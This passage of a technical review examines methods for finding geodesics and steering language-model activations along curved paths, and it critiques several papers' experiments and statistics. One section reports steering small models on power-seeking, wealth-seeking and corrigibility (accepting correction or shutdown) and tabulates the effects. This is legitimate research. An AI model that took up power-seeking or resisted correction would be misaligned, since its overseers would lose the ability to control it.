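Chen and colleagues, whose pendulum experiment appeared earlier, represent the whole curve with a small neural network that maps a number t between 0 and 1 to a latent point. They shift and rescale the output so that t = 0 and t = 1 give the required endpoints, then adjust the network's weights to reduce the curve's length, measured at evenly spaced values of t. The curve is smooth, and measuring it at more points doesn't add parameters. But each new pair of endpoints needs its own training run, and the method uses second derivatives of the decoder, which limits the kinds of layers the decoder can have.

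### Searching a graph

Much of the same team then replaced the continuous search with a search through a finite graph. Chen, Ferroni and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Geodesics for Deep Generative Models*, encoded 1,000 pendulum images and joined each latent point to its four nearest neighbours. For pictures of clothing and chairs, they used 2,000 points with 20 neighbours each. They set each edge's length to that of the straight line between its ends under the decoder metric. This is the neighbour graph from the previous section, but with edge lengths determined by the decoder.

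Their search algorithm, A*, repeatedly extends the route with the smallest sum of the length so far and an estimate of the length remaining. It took 0.09 seconds on average for the pendulum and about 0.02 seconds for clothing. The time depends on the number of points and edges, so it did not grow as the latent space went from 2 to 20 dimensions. The paths were also shorter than those from the curve network. A flexible enough curve could have followed the same route, so the curve network's training had probably settled on a curve that was not the shortest.

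A* is certain to find the shortest route through the graph only if it never overestimates the remaining distance. The paper uses the length of the straight latent line to the target as its estimate. This line can be much longer than the best route, although the paper claims that its length is always an underestimate. On the saddle, the straight line has length 19.5 and the detour 8.5. The straight-line distance between the two decoded images is a safe estimate, because no decoded path can be shorter. With only 2,000 points, searching without any estimate would also be practical.

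A graph search can only move between points in the graph, so even the best path it finds zigzags. Blanchard and Allassonnière combine the two approaches by finding a route through a neighbour graph and then refining it, usually with a solver called GEORCE. The refinement therefore starts from a path that already follows the data.

### One network for every pair

Another option is to train a single network to output a path for any pair of ends. Oozeer and colleagues tested a version with the formula

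c(t) = (1 − t)a + tb + (1 − (2t − 1)⁴) m(a, b, t),

where a and b are the ends and m is the network's output. The factor in front of m is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the path always starts and finishes in the right place. Training minimises the average length over many random pairs, and a new path then takes a single pass.

In early runs, the paths strayed far from the straight line without following the metric, so Oozeer and colleagues left them out of their results. They suspect that the training objective did too little to keep the paths near the data. Their formula for the objective also has no ε term, so movement in thousands of directions adds no length, and only a density penalty discouraged detours in those directions.

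### What it costs

The figures below include only the time per path. The first three rows come from Oozeer and colleagues' weekday task. The last comes from the image models of Chen, Ferroni and colleagues, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Work done beforehand | Time per path |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS through three transformer blocks | None | About 3 minutes |
| L-BFGS through a small encoder | Train the encoder | About 30 seconds |
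| One network for every pair | Train the encoder and the path network | About 0.05 seconds |
| Graph search | Build the graph | 0.02 to 0.09 seconds |

At three minutes each, the 21 pairs of weekdays take about an hour on one GPU, but the time per pair rises with the number of possible answers. For the 91 ages in another of Oozeer and colleagues' tasks, the same scaling gives about 35 minutes per pair, or roughly 100 days for all 4,095 pairs. Their three-minute figure is for a single prompt, so averaging the metric over 16 prompts would take 16 times as long.

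Oozeer and colleagues estimate that a pass through the three blocks takes about a thousand times as much computation as a pass through the encoder, but searching with the blocks was only six times slower. Other parts of the program probably take up much of the 30 seconds, so better code might narrow or widen the gap.

Memory can be a harder limit than time. Blanchard and Allassonnière didn't have enough memory to compute geodesics with the decoder metric, even in a latent space of only 64 dimensions. Instead, they computed the metric at a set of centres and blended its inverse between them. To test the blended metric, they measured how steadily a known quantity increased along each path, with a score of 1 meaning that it never fell. On simulated head scans, where the quantity was tumour size, the blended metric scored 0.96, compared with 0.94 for straight lines. It scored 0.44 on photographs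 of growing plants, where straight lines scored 0.98.

### Checking a path

A converged search has found at best a geodesic, which may not be the shortest path. For example, a search that starts from the backwards route from Monday to Thursday will stay on that route. The length of any path is therefore only an upper limit on the distance, apart from errors due to the spacing of the points.

Sometimes there is more than one shortest path. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle, January and July are opposite each other, and the routes through April and October are equally long. The distance between January and July is still well defined, but they have no unique midpoint. Tiny irregularities or the starting path determine which route the search returns, so a path through April is not evidence that the model represents April, rather than October, as lying between January and July. A straight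 starting path through the centre may not move at all, even with the full gradient, because the sideways pushes cancel out.

The most useful precaution is to run the search from several starting paths and keep the shortest result. The starting paths can include the straight line, a route through a neighbour graph and a few randomly curved lines. If different starts give different paths of nearly equal length, the researcher should report them all. If a path was found with the fixed-metric shortcut, computing the full gradient once at the end will show whether the path is close to a geodesic.

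Adding points tests whether the steps are small enough. For the curve (z, z²), evenly spaced points give a length of 1.460 with two steps and 1.474 with four, against a true value of 1.479. If the length keeps changing as K doubles, it is not yet reliable. Widely spaced points can also miss a narrow region that adds a lot of length.

It also helps to compare the path with the straight line between the same endpoints, both in length under the chosen metric and in how far apart the two lie. If they nearly coincide, the straight line affects the model in much the same way as the path. Under a pullback metric, no path can be shorter than the straight-line distance between the outputs at its endpoints, so a path whose length is close to that distance can't be shortened much.

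## Does steering along curved paths work better than along straight lines?

A shortest path is only useful for steering if the model behaves better along it than along a straight line. In the most detailed test, Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B between the answers to simple addition problems. They drew a smooth curve through the model's average activations, rather than searching for a shortest path, and compared it with the straight line between the same endpoints.

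The problems covered weekdays ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the activation at the prompt's last token in layer 28 of 32, by which point the model has probably computed its answer. For each task, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them across prompts with the same correct answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, that passes exactly through these averages. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve in the same way to the square roots of the model's output probabilities.

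One experiment steered a model from Monday to Thursday by substituting each of 50 points along a path for the activation of an ordinary prompt, then letting the remaining layers finish the computation. Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some cases, near the midpoint, tokens unrelated to the task had more total probability than any single day.

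### Scoring the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues measure this difference with a naturalness score, E_BC, which is lower when the outputs along a path resemble the model's ordinary outputs. Let p(t) be the output distribution at point t, and let M be the curve fitted to the ordinary outputs. Then

E_BC = Σₜ min_{q in M} [ −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t) qᵢ) ].

The inner sum is 1 when p(t) and q are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. It equals 1 − d_H², where d_H is the Hellinger distance. A point therefore adds nothing to the score if its output lies on M, and adds more the farther its output is from M. The paper's main text defines the score as an average along the path, but according to its appendix, the reported values are sums over the 50 points.

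| Task | Prompts | Score along the curve | Score along the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line scores between 2.6 and 3.0 times as high as the curve, and the difference is statistically significant in every task. If the model's ordinary outputs are nearly certain of one day, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday adds −log √0.5, or about 0.35, to the score. The straight line's 0.93 for weekdays is equivalent to fewer than three such outputs among 50 points, so most of its outputs are probably close to natural. For ages, the straight line's score is equivalent to 39 such outputs and the curve's to 15, so even the curve produces outputs that differ somewhat from ordinary ones.

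The score doesn't depend on whether the outputs move through the days in order, or move at all. A path that never left Monday would score close to zero, and so would one that switched abruptly from a confident Monday to a confident Thursday. The claim that the curve gives an orderly sequence of answers therefore rests on plots of the outputs, which do look orderly. Wurgaft and colleagues also give no score for unsteered prompts. Ordinary outputs scatter around their averages, so such a score would show how much of the curve's 0.34 is normal variation.

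The two methods also replaced different amounts of the activation. Linear steering overwrote all 4,096 numbers, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components and kept the rest from the prompt. This difference should not matter for the weekday and letter tasks. The activations of 49 weekday prompts can vary in at most 48 directions around their average, and those of 48 letter prompts in at most 47, so 64 components can capture all of that variation. As long as the steered prompts come from the same sets, both methods give the same values outside those components. The curve's advantage for weekdays and letters is about as large as for months and ages, so the difference in how much was replaced probably doesn't explain it.

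### Passing through the answers in between

The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. Substituting Tuesday's average at layer 28 should make the model answer "Tuesday", because those activations normally lead to that answer. Steering along the curve is therefore almost certain to produce the days in order, whatever shape the curve has between the averages. The straight line uses only the averages for Monday and Thursday, so it need not pass through the other two.

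A fairer comparison would be with a broken line, made of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the ideal weekday circle, this line stays within 0.10 of the arc, while the midpoint of the direct chord is 0.78 away from it. Most of the curve's advantage could therefore come from passing through the intermediate averages rather than from the curvature between them. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report this comparison or break the scores down by how far apart the endpoints are. If the curvature itself mattered, the curve would have an advantage even between Monday and Tuesday, which have no day between them.

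The experiment does test the points between the averages, which make up most of the 50. Their low scores show that their outputs stay near the output curve. But the output curve between Tuesday and Wednesday is also an interpolation, since Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it through average outputs. A low score between two days therefore shows that the last few layers turn one smooth interpolation into something close to another. It doesn't show that the model would ever produce those intermediate states by itself, and Gupta and colleagues found little sign that it does for weekdays.

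A stronger test would fit the curve to only some of the averages. With 91 ages, a researcher could fit it to the even ages, then check whether the point halfway between 36 and 38 makes the model answer "37". If it does, the curve has predicted a state it was not fitted to. Another control would run the curve through the averages in a shuffled order. The shuffled curve would still pass through natural states at each average, so comparing its score with the original's would show how much the correct order contributes. Neither test appears in the paper's appendices.

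The choice of path also matters only if the researcher stops partway. The curve and the straight line end at the same average activation, so either works for getting the model to say "Thursday". The intermediate states matter more when the goal is a partial change, such as making a chatbot slightly more cheerful.

### Distances along two curves

Before steering, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. The correlation was 0.999 for both letters and ages (weekdays and months are covered earlier). Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. They conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning that distances along one are roughly proportional to distances along the other.

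As with the weekday loops earlier, two curves that visit the answers in the same order can easily produce high correlations. Suppose two curves each pass through 91 ages, and the gaps between consecutive ages vary independently on each curve, with a standard deviation of half the average gap. The distances between all pairs of ages still correlate at about 0.99 across the two curves, because distance on both depends mostly on how many years separate the ages. For a correlation of 0.999, the gaps must be more even than that, or uneven in the same places on both curves. Either would be a property of the model, but even gaps could simply mean that the model treats each extra year much like the last.

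The appendix removes one source of inflation by excluding pairs of points that lie on the same stretch between two averages. It doesn't, however, compare the result with curves whose points are in the same order but have unrelated gaps. The lowest value, 0.89 for months, may be the most informative. The gaps between months evidently differ between the two curves, so the isometry is rougher there.

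The low correlations for straight lines are also harder to interpret than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight-line distances between activations with distances along the output curve. If the model is confident, the direct Hellinger distance between its outputs for ages 20 and 40 is close to 1, and so is the distance between its outputs for 20 and 80. Direct distances between outputs therefore level off for ages that are far apart, and straight-line distances between activations may well level off too. Comparing straight-line distances in both spaces would be a fairer test, and the correlations might be much higher.

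### Working backwards from the outputs

In the more convincing experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from outputs to activations. They took 20 evenly spaced distributions along the output curve and searched for a path through activation space that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and adjusted ten control points, without using the activation curve. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, using an R² that is 1 for a perfect match.

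| Task | R² of the recovered path | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve-fitting method did not guarantee this result. Eight weekday probabilities are too few to determine a point in the 32 dimensions searched, so many other activations could have produced the same outputs. The search still ended closer to the model's ordinary activations than it started.

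Two features of the measurement bias it in favour of the recovered path, though. Those 32 dimensions come from the model's own activations, which favours paths near them. The R² also counts only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it would not fall if the recovered path deviated in some other direction. A researcher could check this by reporting the distance between the two paths in all 64 components.

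The low value for ages may come from a problem with the search. One example path runs from 36 to 91, passing 54 ages in between, which is a lot to follow with ten control points and 20 target distributions.

### Grids, rings of uncertainty and a toy car

The model could have learned the order of days and months from its training text. To test an arrangement it can't have seen, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, each a neighbour on the grid of the word before. With a walk this long, Llama 3.1 8B learns which words can come next. On a larger version, a 9 × 9 cylinder, it gave more than 80% of its probability to valid neighbours.

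They fitted a surface through the average activation for each position and steered along it. Moving along a row changed mainly the predicted horizontal position, and moving along a column changed mainly the vertical one. Steering along a straight line again made the output jump from one end to the other. Distances along the surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the matching output surface for both the grid and the cylinder. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder.

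The experiment shows that orderly steering doesn't depend on associations from training. Independent control of rows and columns is less surprising, because the researchers took the surface's coordinates from the true grid, and the surface passes exactly through the average for every position. A path along one row therefore visits that row's averages. The evidence for steering on the grid and cylinder consists of plotted examples, with no naturalness scores.

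In a smaller demonstration, Wurgaft and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on weekday problems, which get harder and make the model less certain as more days are added. They averaged activations separately for additions of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days and found a stack of rings. In the first three groups, steering around a ring kept the days in order, and the outputs were less certain in each successive group. Steering along a curved path can apparently change the day without changing the model's certainty much, but steering along a straight line through the middle probably wouldn't.

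The last experiment used a small network trained to predict the next frame of video from Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. Its activations for positions near the left wall and near the goal lie close together, even though the positions are far apart. Straight-line distances between activations therefore had almost no correlation with distances along the output curve (0.06), while distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.996.

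That comparison is close to circular. Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "output" from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each car position, not from the predicted frames, so the output curve is the activation curve passed through a fixed formula. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that the reverse search reduced the average distance from the activation curve from 2.22 to 0.29. The predicted frames are better evidence because the network itself produced them. In those frames, the car climbed the hill smoothly when steered along the curve, but along the straight line it became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination.

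Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. In all four language tasks, the possible outputs are the concept's own values, which isn't true of traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to refuse requests. They looked only at the next token. They also needed the correct answers to compute the averages, and for most tasks the order of the answers too, though a follow-up covered in the next section works without labels. Finally, they steered the answer itself. Steering an intermediate quantity that the model uses to work out an answer would be more useful, but they leave that to future work.

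### Steering a bell curve

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of separate answers by using a quantity that varies continuously. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so the researchers could compare each steered output with the exact distribution they wanted.

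With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth, bent curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to 500. Going halfway along the straight line towards the average activation for 700 shifted the mean but made the output much wider than intended. Following a spline through the intermediate averages kept the standard deviation closer to 100. They present this comparison in plots and give no score for either method.

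It is not obvious that the straight line should fail here, because the researchers intervened in the last layer, where the model's scores for the next token depend almost linearly on the activation. A straight line there is therefore nearly the e-geodesic described earlier, whose midpoint is the square root of the product of the two distributions, rescaled. For normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, that midpoint is the normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. The last normalisation step changes the length of the activation, but a shorter vector at the midpoint would tend to give a narrower output after rescaling.

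The extra width therefore probably comes from the model's outputs not being exactly normal. Suppose the model never gives a number less than e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the probability of the most likely number, whereas an exact normal distribution with mean 300 would give 700 far less. Then at the midpoint of the straight line, 300 and 700 would each have 61% of the probability of 500, instead of the target distribution's 14%. If this is the explanation, the straight line fails because of small errors in the probabilities of very unlikely numbers, and the bend in the activation curve reflects those errors more than the shape of the concept.

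Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with linear probes, classifiers trained to predict the mean from the activations. The probes distinguished nine means ranging from 300 to 700 with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. Steering along the difference between the probe for 700 and the probe for 300 again widened the output distribution. Steering through a smooth sequence of probe directions kept the standard deviation roughly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

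Another of their experiments complicates the idea of a natural path. The numbers in the list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's own predictions moved to the new mean quickly, but they became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model passes through wide distributions when it changes its estimate in response to evidence, much as it does under linear steering. Whether the activations are similar in the two cases is an open question, but the result at least suggests that a wide output halfway between two means isn't necessarily unnatural, even if it isn't what the researcher wanted.

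Steering two quantities at once may be harder still. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two displacements to predict the activation for a new combination. The predictions missed the true average activations, so adding two separately fitted curves doesn't give an accurate map of both quantities. The researchers also caution that their results cover only numerical data.

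### A ratio that depends on the units

For personality traits and attitudes there is no obvious list of intermediate values to average. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure whether activation space is curved for such concepts before steering along curves. For each concept, they trained several VAEs on a language model's activations, averaged the pullback metrics of the decoders, and searched for the shortest path between random pairs of activations. They then divided the length of the path by the Euclidean distance between the two latent codes:

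R = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

According to Raval and colleagues, a flat space would give values of R near 1. They found that many values were well above 1 and that their distribution varied by concept, which they take as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

The ratio can't support that conclusion because its two lengths are in different units. The numerator is a length in activation space, measured with the decoder's metric, while the denominator is a distance between latent codes. A decoder that only multiplies by three, x = 3z, produces a flat space but gives R = 3 for every pair. The paper's appendix describes the calculation step by step and includes no correction for scale.

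The problem probably matters in practice because VAE training pushes the codes towards a standard spread, however widely the activations spread. If the activations for one concept spread five times as widely as the codes, the decoder has to stretch distances by about five. Differences between concepts may therefore reflect only how widely each concept's activations spread. A range of ratios isn't evidence of curvature either, because the flat decoder x = (3z₁, z₂) gives any ratio from 1 to 3, depending on the direction between the codes.

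A simple correction is to divide the path's length by the straight-line distance between the decoded endpoints, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, so that any linear decoder gives exactly 1. For the curve (z, z²) between z = 0 and z = 1, the original formula gives 1.48 and the corrected one gives 1.479/1.414, or 1.05. The corrected ratio would still need a check on artificial flat data, because disagreement between the decoders in an ensemble also adds length.

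### Curves without geodesics

Raval and colleagues steer using kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), not this metric or its geodesics. Kernel PCA finds the main directions of variation in a space that includes products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. For two coordinates x₁ and x₂, a kernel of degree two adds x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A straight line in this new space generally corresponds to a curve in the original one.

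The method has four steps:

1. Fit kernel PCA with 20 components to activations from examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't.
2. Compute the average of each group in the new space, and take the direction from one average to the other.
3. For each token the model generates, convert its activation to the new space and move it a chosen distance in that direction.
4. Convert the result back approximately, then add whatever part of the original activation the 20 components couldn't reproduce.

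The comparison method, linear steering, adds a multiple of the difference between the two group averages in ordinary activation space. Raval and colleagues tested both methods on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. They looked at four behaviours: identifying as an AI (self-awareness), seeking wealth, seeking power, and accepting correction or shutdown (corrigibility). For each behaviour, they measured how much steering raised the probability of the matching answer to a two-option question. For four traits, a second language model scored open-ended answers from 0 to 100.

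| | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (percentage points) | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour (change in score) | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
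| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

In the table, Curveball steering has the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons and linear steering in five, with one tie. The abstract nevertheless describes Curveball as consistently better. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the two-option questions. On open-ended answers, linear steering has the larger effect in four comparisons and Curveball in three, and the average change in score is 64.8 for linear steering and 59.6 for Curveball.

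The largest gap, 93.4 for curved steering against 2.1 for linear steering on corrigibility in Phi, is also the hardest to interpret. Linear steering barely moved any of Phi's answers to two-option questions, yet it changed the same model's open-ended answers by 61 to 90 points. The linear method may therefore have needed a greater strength or a different layer for the two-option questions, and a table of the best result at each of several layers would help to settle this. The trait scores also measure only how strongly a trait appears, so a rude answer can score 100 even if it doesn't answer the question.

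Raval and colleagues tested the role of curvature directly with artificial data. They placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions and varied the sphere's radius, since smaller spheres are more curved. Curveball's advantage grew with curvature, and on the most curved spheres its points ended up about a third as far from the data as those from linear steering. But in this test, Curveball converted points back to the original space by taking a weighted average of the training data, which can't land far outside the data. Linear steering has no such limit and overshoots when the strength is too high. Any method that kept its results near the training data would probably have had some of the same advantage.

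Their analysis of why the method works also suggests a simpler alternative. When they divided the activations for corrigibility into clusters, the best linear direction for each cluster differed substantially from the overall one. Kernel PCA adapts to these differences, but a separate steering vector for each cluster would too. The researchers computed these vectors but did not report steering with them. Cluster vectors would also take much less computation. Kernel PCA has to compare each new token's activation with all the stored training activations (1,500 to 2,000 when the researchers subsample large datasets), whereas linear steering only adds one vector.

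### Where curved paths have an advantage

The best evidence for curved paths comes from concepts whose values have a known order or arrangement, such as days, ages, means and positions on a grid. For these concepts, steering along a curve through the averages for each value gives more orderly intermediate outputs than steering along a straight line between the two ends. However, the outputs are single tokens, and the scores come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The results for the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter models are shown only in plots.

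The only results for longer text in these experiments are the trait scores for Curveball steering, where neither curved nor straight steering is clearly better. Traits also lack the clearly defined intermediate values that made the weekday experiments work. A researcher can collect activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which fall between Monday and Thursday, but has to decide what counts as 40% sad before averaging the activations for it.

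None of the three studies used a strong linear baseline. Their straight lines join two averages or two probe directions without using the values in between. For ordered concepts, the most informative baseline to add would be a broken line through the intermediate averages. For traits, the equivalent would be a separate vector for each cluster. The researchers could easily test both on data they already have. If a curve can't beat these baselines, a researcher can still steer well by collecting activations for the intermediate values, without fitting a curve or choosing a Riemannian metric.

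## Metrics computed by a trained neural network

Steering through averages requires labelled examples of every intermediate value, and usually their order. Researchers can instead train a second network to compute a Riemannian metric, called a learned metric, and then search for the shortest paths under it.

The network can be trained on any table of distances between examples. For a language model, these could be distances between outputs, which a program can compute without labelled prompts. Once trained, the network gives a metric at every point in the space, whereas a neighbour graph only gives distances between the points it contains. A small network can also replace the last few blocks of a language model to save computation. Blanchard and Allassonnière, citing *A Review on Riemannian Metric Learning* (2025), say the difficulty is designing a metric that is both practical to compute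 and flexible enough to describe the data.

### Three designs

The matrix G(z) must be symmetric with positive eigenvalues at every point, and an ordinary network's output does not reliably meet this condition. One solution is to have the network output a Cholesky factor L(z), a matrix with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, and compute the metric as G = LLᵀ. Every symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has exactly one such factor, so this design can produce any Riemannian metric.

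For example, if L has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0.5), then G has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4.25). Under this metric, the step (1, 0) has length 1 and the step (0, 1) has length 2.06, but the diagonal step (2, −1) has length only 0.5. The network can therefore make any direction short or long, not just the coordinate axes. The drawback is the size of L, which has three free entries in two dimensions but about 8.4 million at every point in Llama's activation space.

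A much smaller design outputs one positive number per point and uses it to rescale space equally in all directions, like the earlier density metrics. In one version that Blanchard and Allassonnière tested, the metric is

G(z) = I / (h(z) + λ),

where h(z) is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the data. Training adjusts the weights until h is close to 1 at the data points. With λ = 0.001, a step far from the data is about 32 times as long as the same step among the data.

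The third design trains an encoder φ, which maps each activation to a shorter list of k numbers, and uses its pullback metric,

G = JφᵀJφ + εI.

As before, the small ε keeps all the eigenvalues positive. For an encoder with seven outputs, Jφ has about 29,000 entries in Llama's activation space. Training is also simpler, because the program can compare the straight-line distance between two encodings with the required distance. With the other designs, it would have to find a shortest path for each comparison.

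### Different costs in each direction

All three designs give a step and its reverse the same length, because replacing v with −v leaves vᵀGv unchanged. Blanchard and Allassonnière argue that this is wrong for processes with a natural direction, such as the growth of a tumour. They train a Randers metric, which adds a term that depends on direction:

F(z, v) = √(vᵀG(z)v) + ω(z)·v.

A network computes the vector ω(z), whose length is limited so that the step length F is always positive. On a line with G = 1 and ω = −0.5, a step of 1 to the right has length 0.5 and a step of 1 to the left has length 1.5. F is a Finsler metric, as is the step length averaged over random decoders.

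Training requires a score for each example, such as the size of the tumour in a scan. The program compares each latent point with its nearest neighbours and adjusts ω until it points towards those with lower scores. The metric assigns shorter lengths to steps against ω, and therefore to steps towards higher scores. A second network sets the strength of ω according to how accurately its direction separates higher-scoring neighbours from lower-scoring ones. If the direction does no better than chance, the strength is zero and the metric is symmetric.

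Adding ω often has no effect on the shortest path between two fixed points. If ω is the gradient of some function ψ, it adds the same amount, ψ(b) − ψ(a), to the length of every path from a to b. For example, if the symmetric distance is 3 and ψ is lower by 1 at b, the distance from a to b is 2 and the distance back is 4, but the shortest path is the same both ways. In Blanchard and Allassonnière's experiments, adding ω left most of the scores for paths between two given images almost unchanged.

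The difference between the symmetric and Randers metrics appeared when a geodesic started from a single image and had no fixed destination. Each path received a score between −1, for a steady fall, and 1, for a steady rise. On simulated head scans, with Euclidean distance as the base metric, the average score was 0.02 under the symmetric metric and 1.0 under the Randers metric. The simulated tumour's area barely changed on average under the symmetric metric but grew by 86% under the Randers metric. On photographs of growing plants, the average scores were −0.05 under the symmetric metric and 1.0 under the Randers metric.

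However, the two kinds of path also started in different directions. The Randers paths began almost exactly along the direction learned from the scores, and the program nudged them back towards it at each step. The symmetric paths began in random directions, so their average score was bound to be near zero. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so many of them rose or fell quite steadily, but about as many fell as rose. A random direction in this 64-dimensional latent space also has a typical cosine of only 0.125 with the direction of growth, so tumour size should change only slightly.

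A fair control would start the symmetric geodesics in the learned direction too. Without that control, the results show that the learned direction helps with extrapolation, but not that the asymmetric metric does. In one comparison, weakening the alignment with the learned direction from 0.999 to 0.5 cut the growth from 75% to 37%. A competing method that used the same scores to learn a flow through latent space, with no Randers metric, also scored 0.97 on the scans and 0.87 on the plants.

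### The geometry-aware autoencoder

*Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoders for Warped Riemannian Metric Learning and Generative Modeling* (2024) presents the best-developed encoder design, the geometry-aware generative autoencoder (GAGA). Sun, Liao and colleagues built it mainly for biology, and their data record which genes are active in individual cells. A path between two cells could represent a stem cell developing into a specialised one.

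GAGA starts with a table of distances dᵢⱼ between training examples, usually derived from a neighbour graph. It trains the encoder to reproduce them by minimising

L_dist = (1/N) Σ_{i<j} e^(−ζdᵢⱼ) (‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)²,

where N is the number of examples. The squared term is the error in the distance between two encodings. The exponential factor gives less weight to errors in long distances, and ζ controls how quickly that weight falls. A decoder learns at the same time to reconstruct each example from its encoding, so the encoder can't discard everything except the distances. On simulated cells arranged along developmental paths, adding the distance loss raised the correlation between latent distances and true distances from 0.43 to 0.60.

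Even if an encoder matches the distances between examples, a shortest path under its metric can stray from them. Suppose an encoder places the weekdays on a circle of radius 1, with all neighbouring days the right distance apart. If it maps some path through activation space onto the chord from Monday to Thursday, that path has length 1.95, ignoring the small ε term. The path around the circle has length 2.69, so the shortest path cuts across the circle. Sun and colleagues warn that the encoder's metric is accurate only near the training data and that shortest paths under it can leave the data.

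Their remedy is to add one more coordinate to the encoding, βs(x), where s is close to zero on the data and grows away from it. They train s as a discriminator, a network that separates real examples from artificial ones placed off the data. The metric becomes

G = JφᵀJφ + β²∇s∇sᵀ.

A path that leaves the data now has to rise in the extra coordinate and come back down. In the weekday example, the arc becomes the shorter route once βs reaches about 0.93 at the chord's midpoint. Like a decoder's uncertainty term, s adds length only where it changes, so the method depends on s rising reliably as a path leaves the data.

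Sun and colleagues measured how much this term matters on simple surfaces, where they could calculate the correct distances. The table gives the mean squared error in the length of the shortest path.

| Surface | Graph search | Encoder alone | Encoder with the extra coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 4.40 | 143.70 | 3.76 |
| Hemisphere | 4.83 | 43.20 | 0.47 |
| Saddle | 1.87 | 55.59 | 4.11 |
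| Torus | 5.01 | 271.84 | 4.09 |

Removing the extra coordinate makes the error 14 to 92 times as large, so most of the accuracy comes from the term that keeps paths near the data. The advantage over graph search is less clear, because graph search was better on the saddle and the errors varied so much that the differences on the ellipsoid and torus may not be meaningful. But unlike a graph, a learned metric can produce new points along the path.

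The biological data allowed a stronger test, because predictions could be compared with real cells that were absent from training. Sun and colleagues removed all the cells measured at one point in time, then predicted them by interpolating between the remaining times. On two datasets reduced to 50 dimensions, GAGA's error was 23.3 and 19.7, compared with 34.2 and 36.1 for the best alternative. The predictions also depended on how the method paired earlier cells with later ones, so the metric may not explain all of the improvement.

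### Steering with an encoder trained on outputs

Oozeer and colleagues adapted GAGA to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model. They used the weekday, month, letter and age problems from Wurgaft and colleagues and again intervened at layer 28. Their encoder takes all 4,096 numbers of an activation and outputs one number per possible answer. For training, they used Hellinger distances between the model's output distributions, restricted to the possible answers plus one class for everything else.

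The method needs a list of the words that count as answers, but it doesn't need labelled prompts, average activations for each answer or an order for the answers. Oozeer and colleagues did use averages from labelled prompts as the endpoints of their test paths and to score the results. In practice, an activation from any prompt that produces the desired answer could serve as an endpoint.

Oozeer and colleagues made two changes that affect what the encoder can learn. They set ζ to 0.1. Because a Hellinger distance is at most 1, the weight on a pair of examples never falls below 0.905, so long distances count almost as much as short ones. They also added a loss on individual outputs, which compares encodings with the square roots of the output probabilities. In effect, the encoder is a small approximation of the model's last layers, trained to predict how likely each answer is.

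For each pair of answers, they searched for a shortest path under the encoder's metric and substituted 50 points along it into 16 prompts. They compared this path with a straight line and with a smooth curve through the labelled averages. The table gives the naturalness score E_BC (lower is more natural).

| Task | Possible answers | Encoder | Straight line | Labelled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
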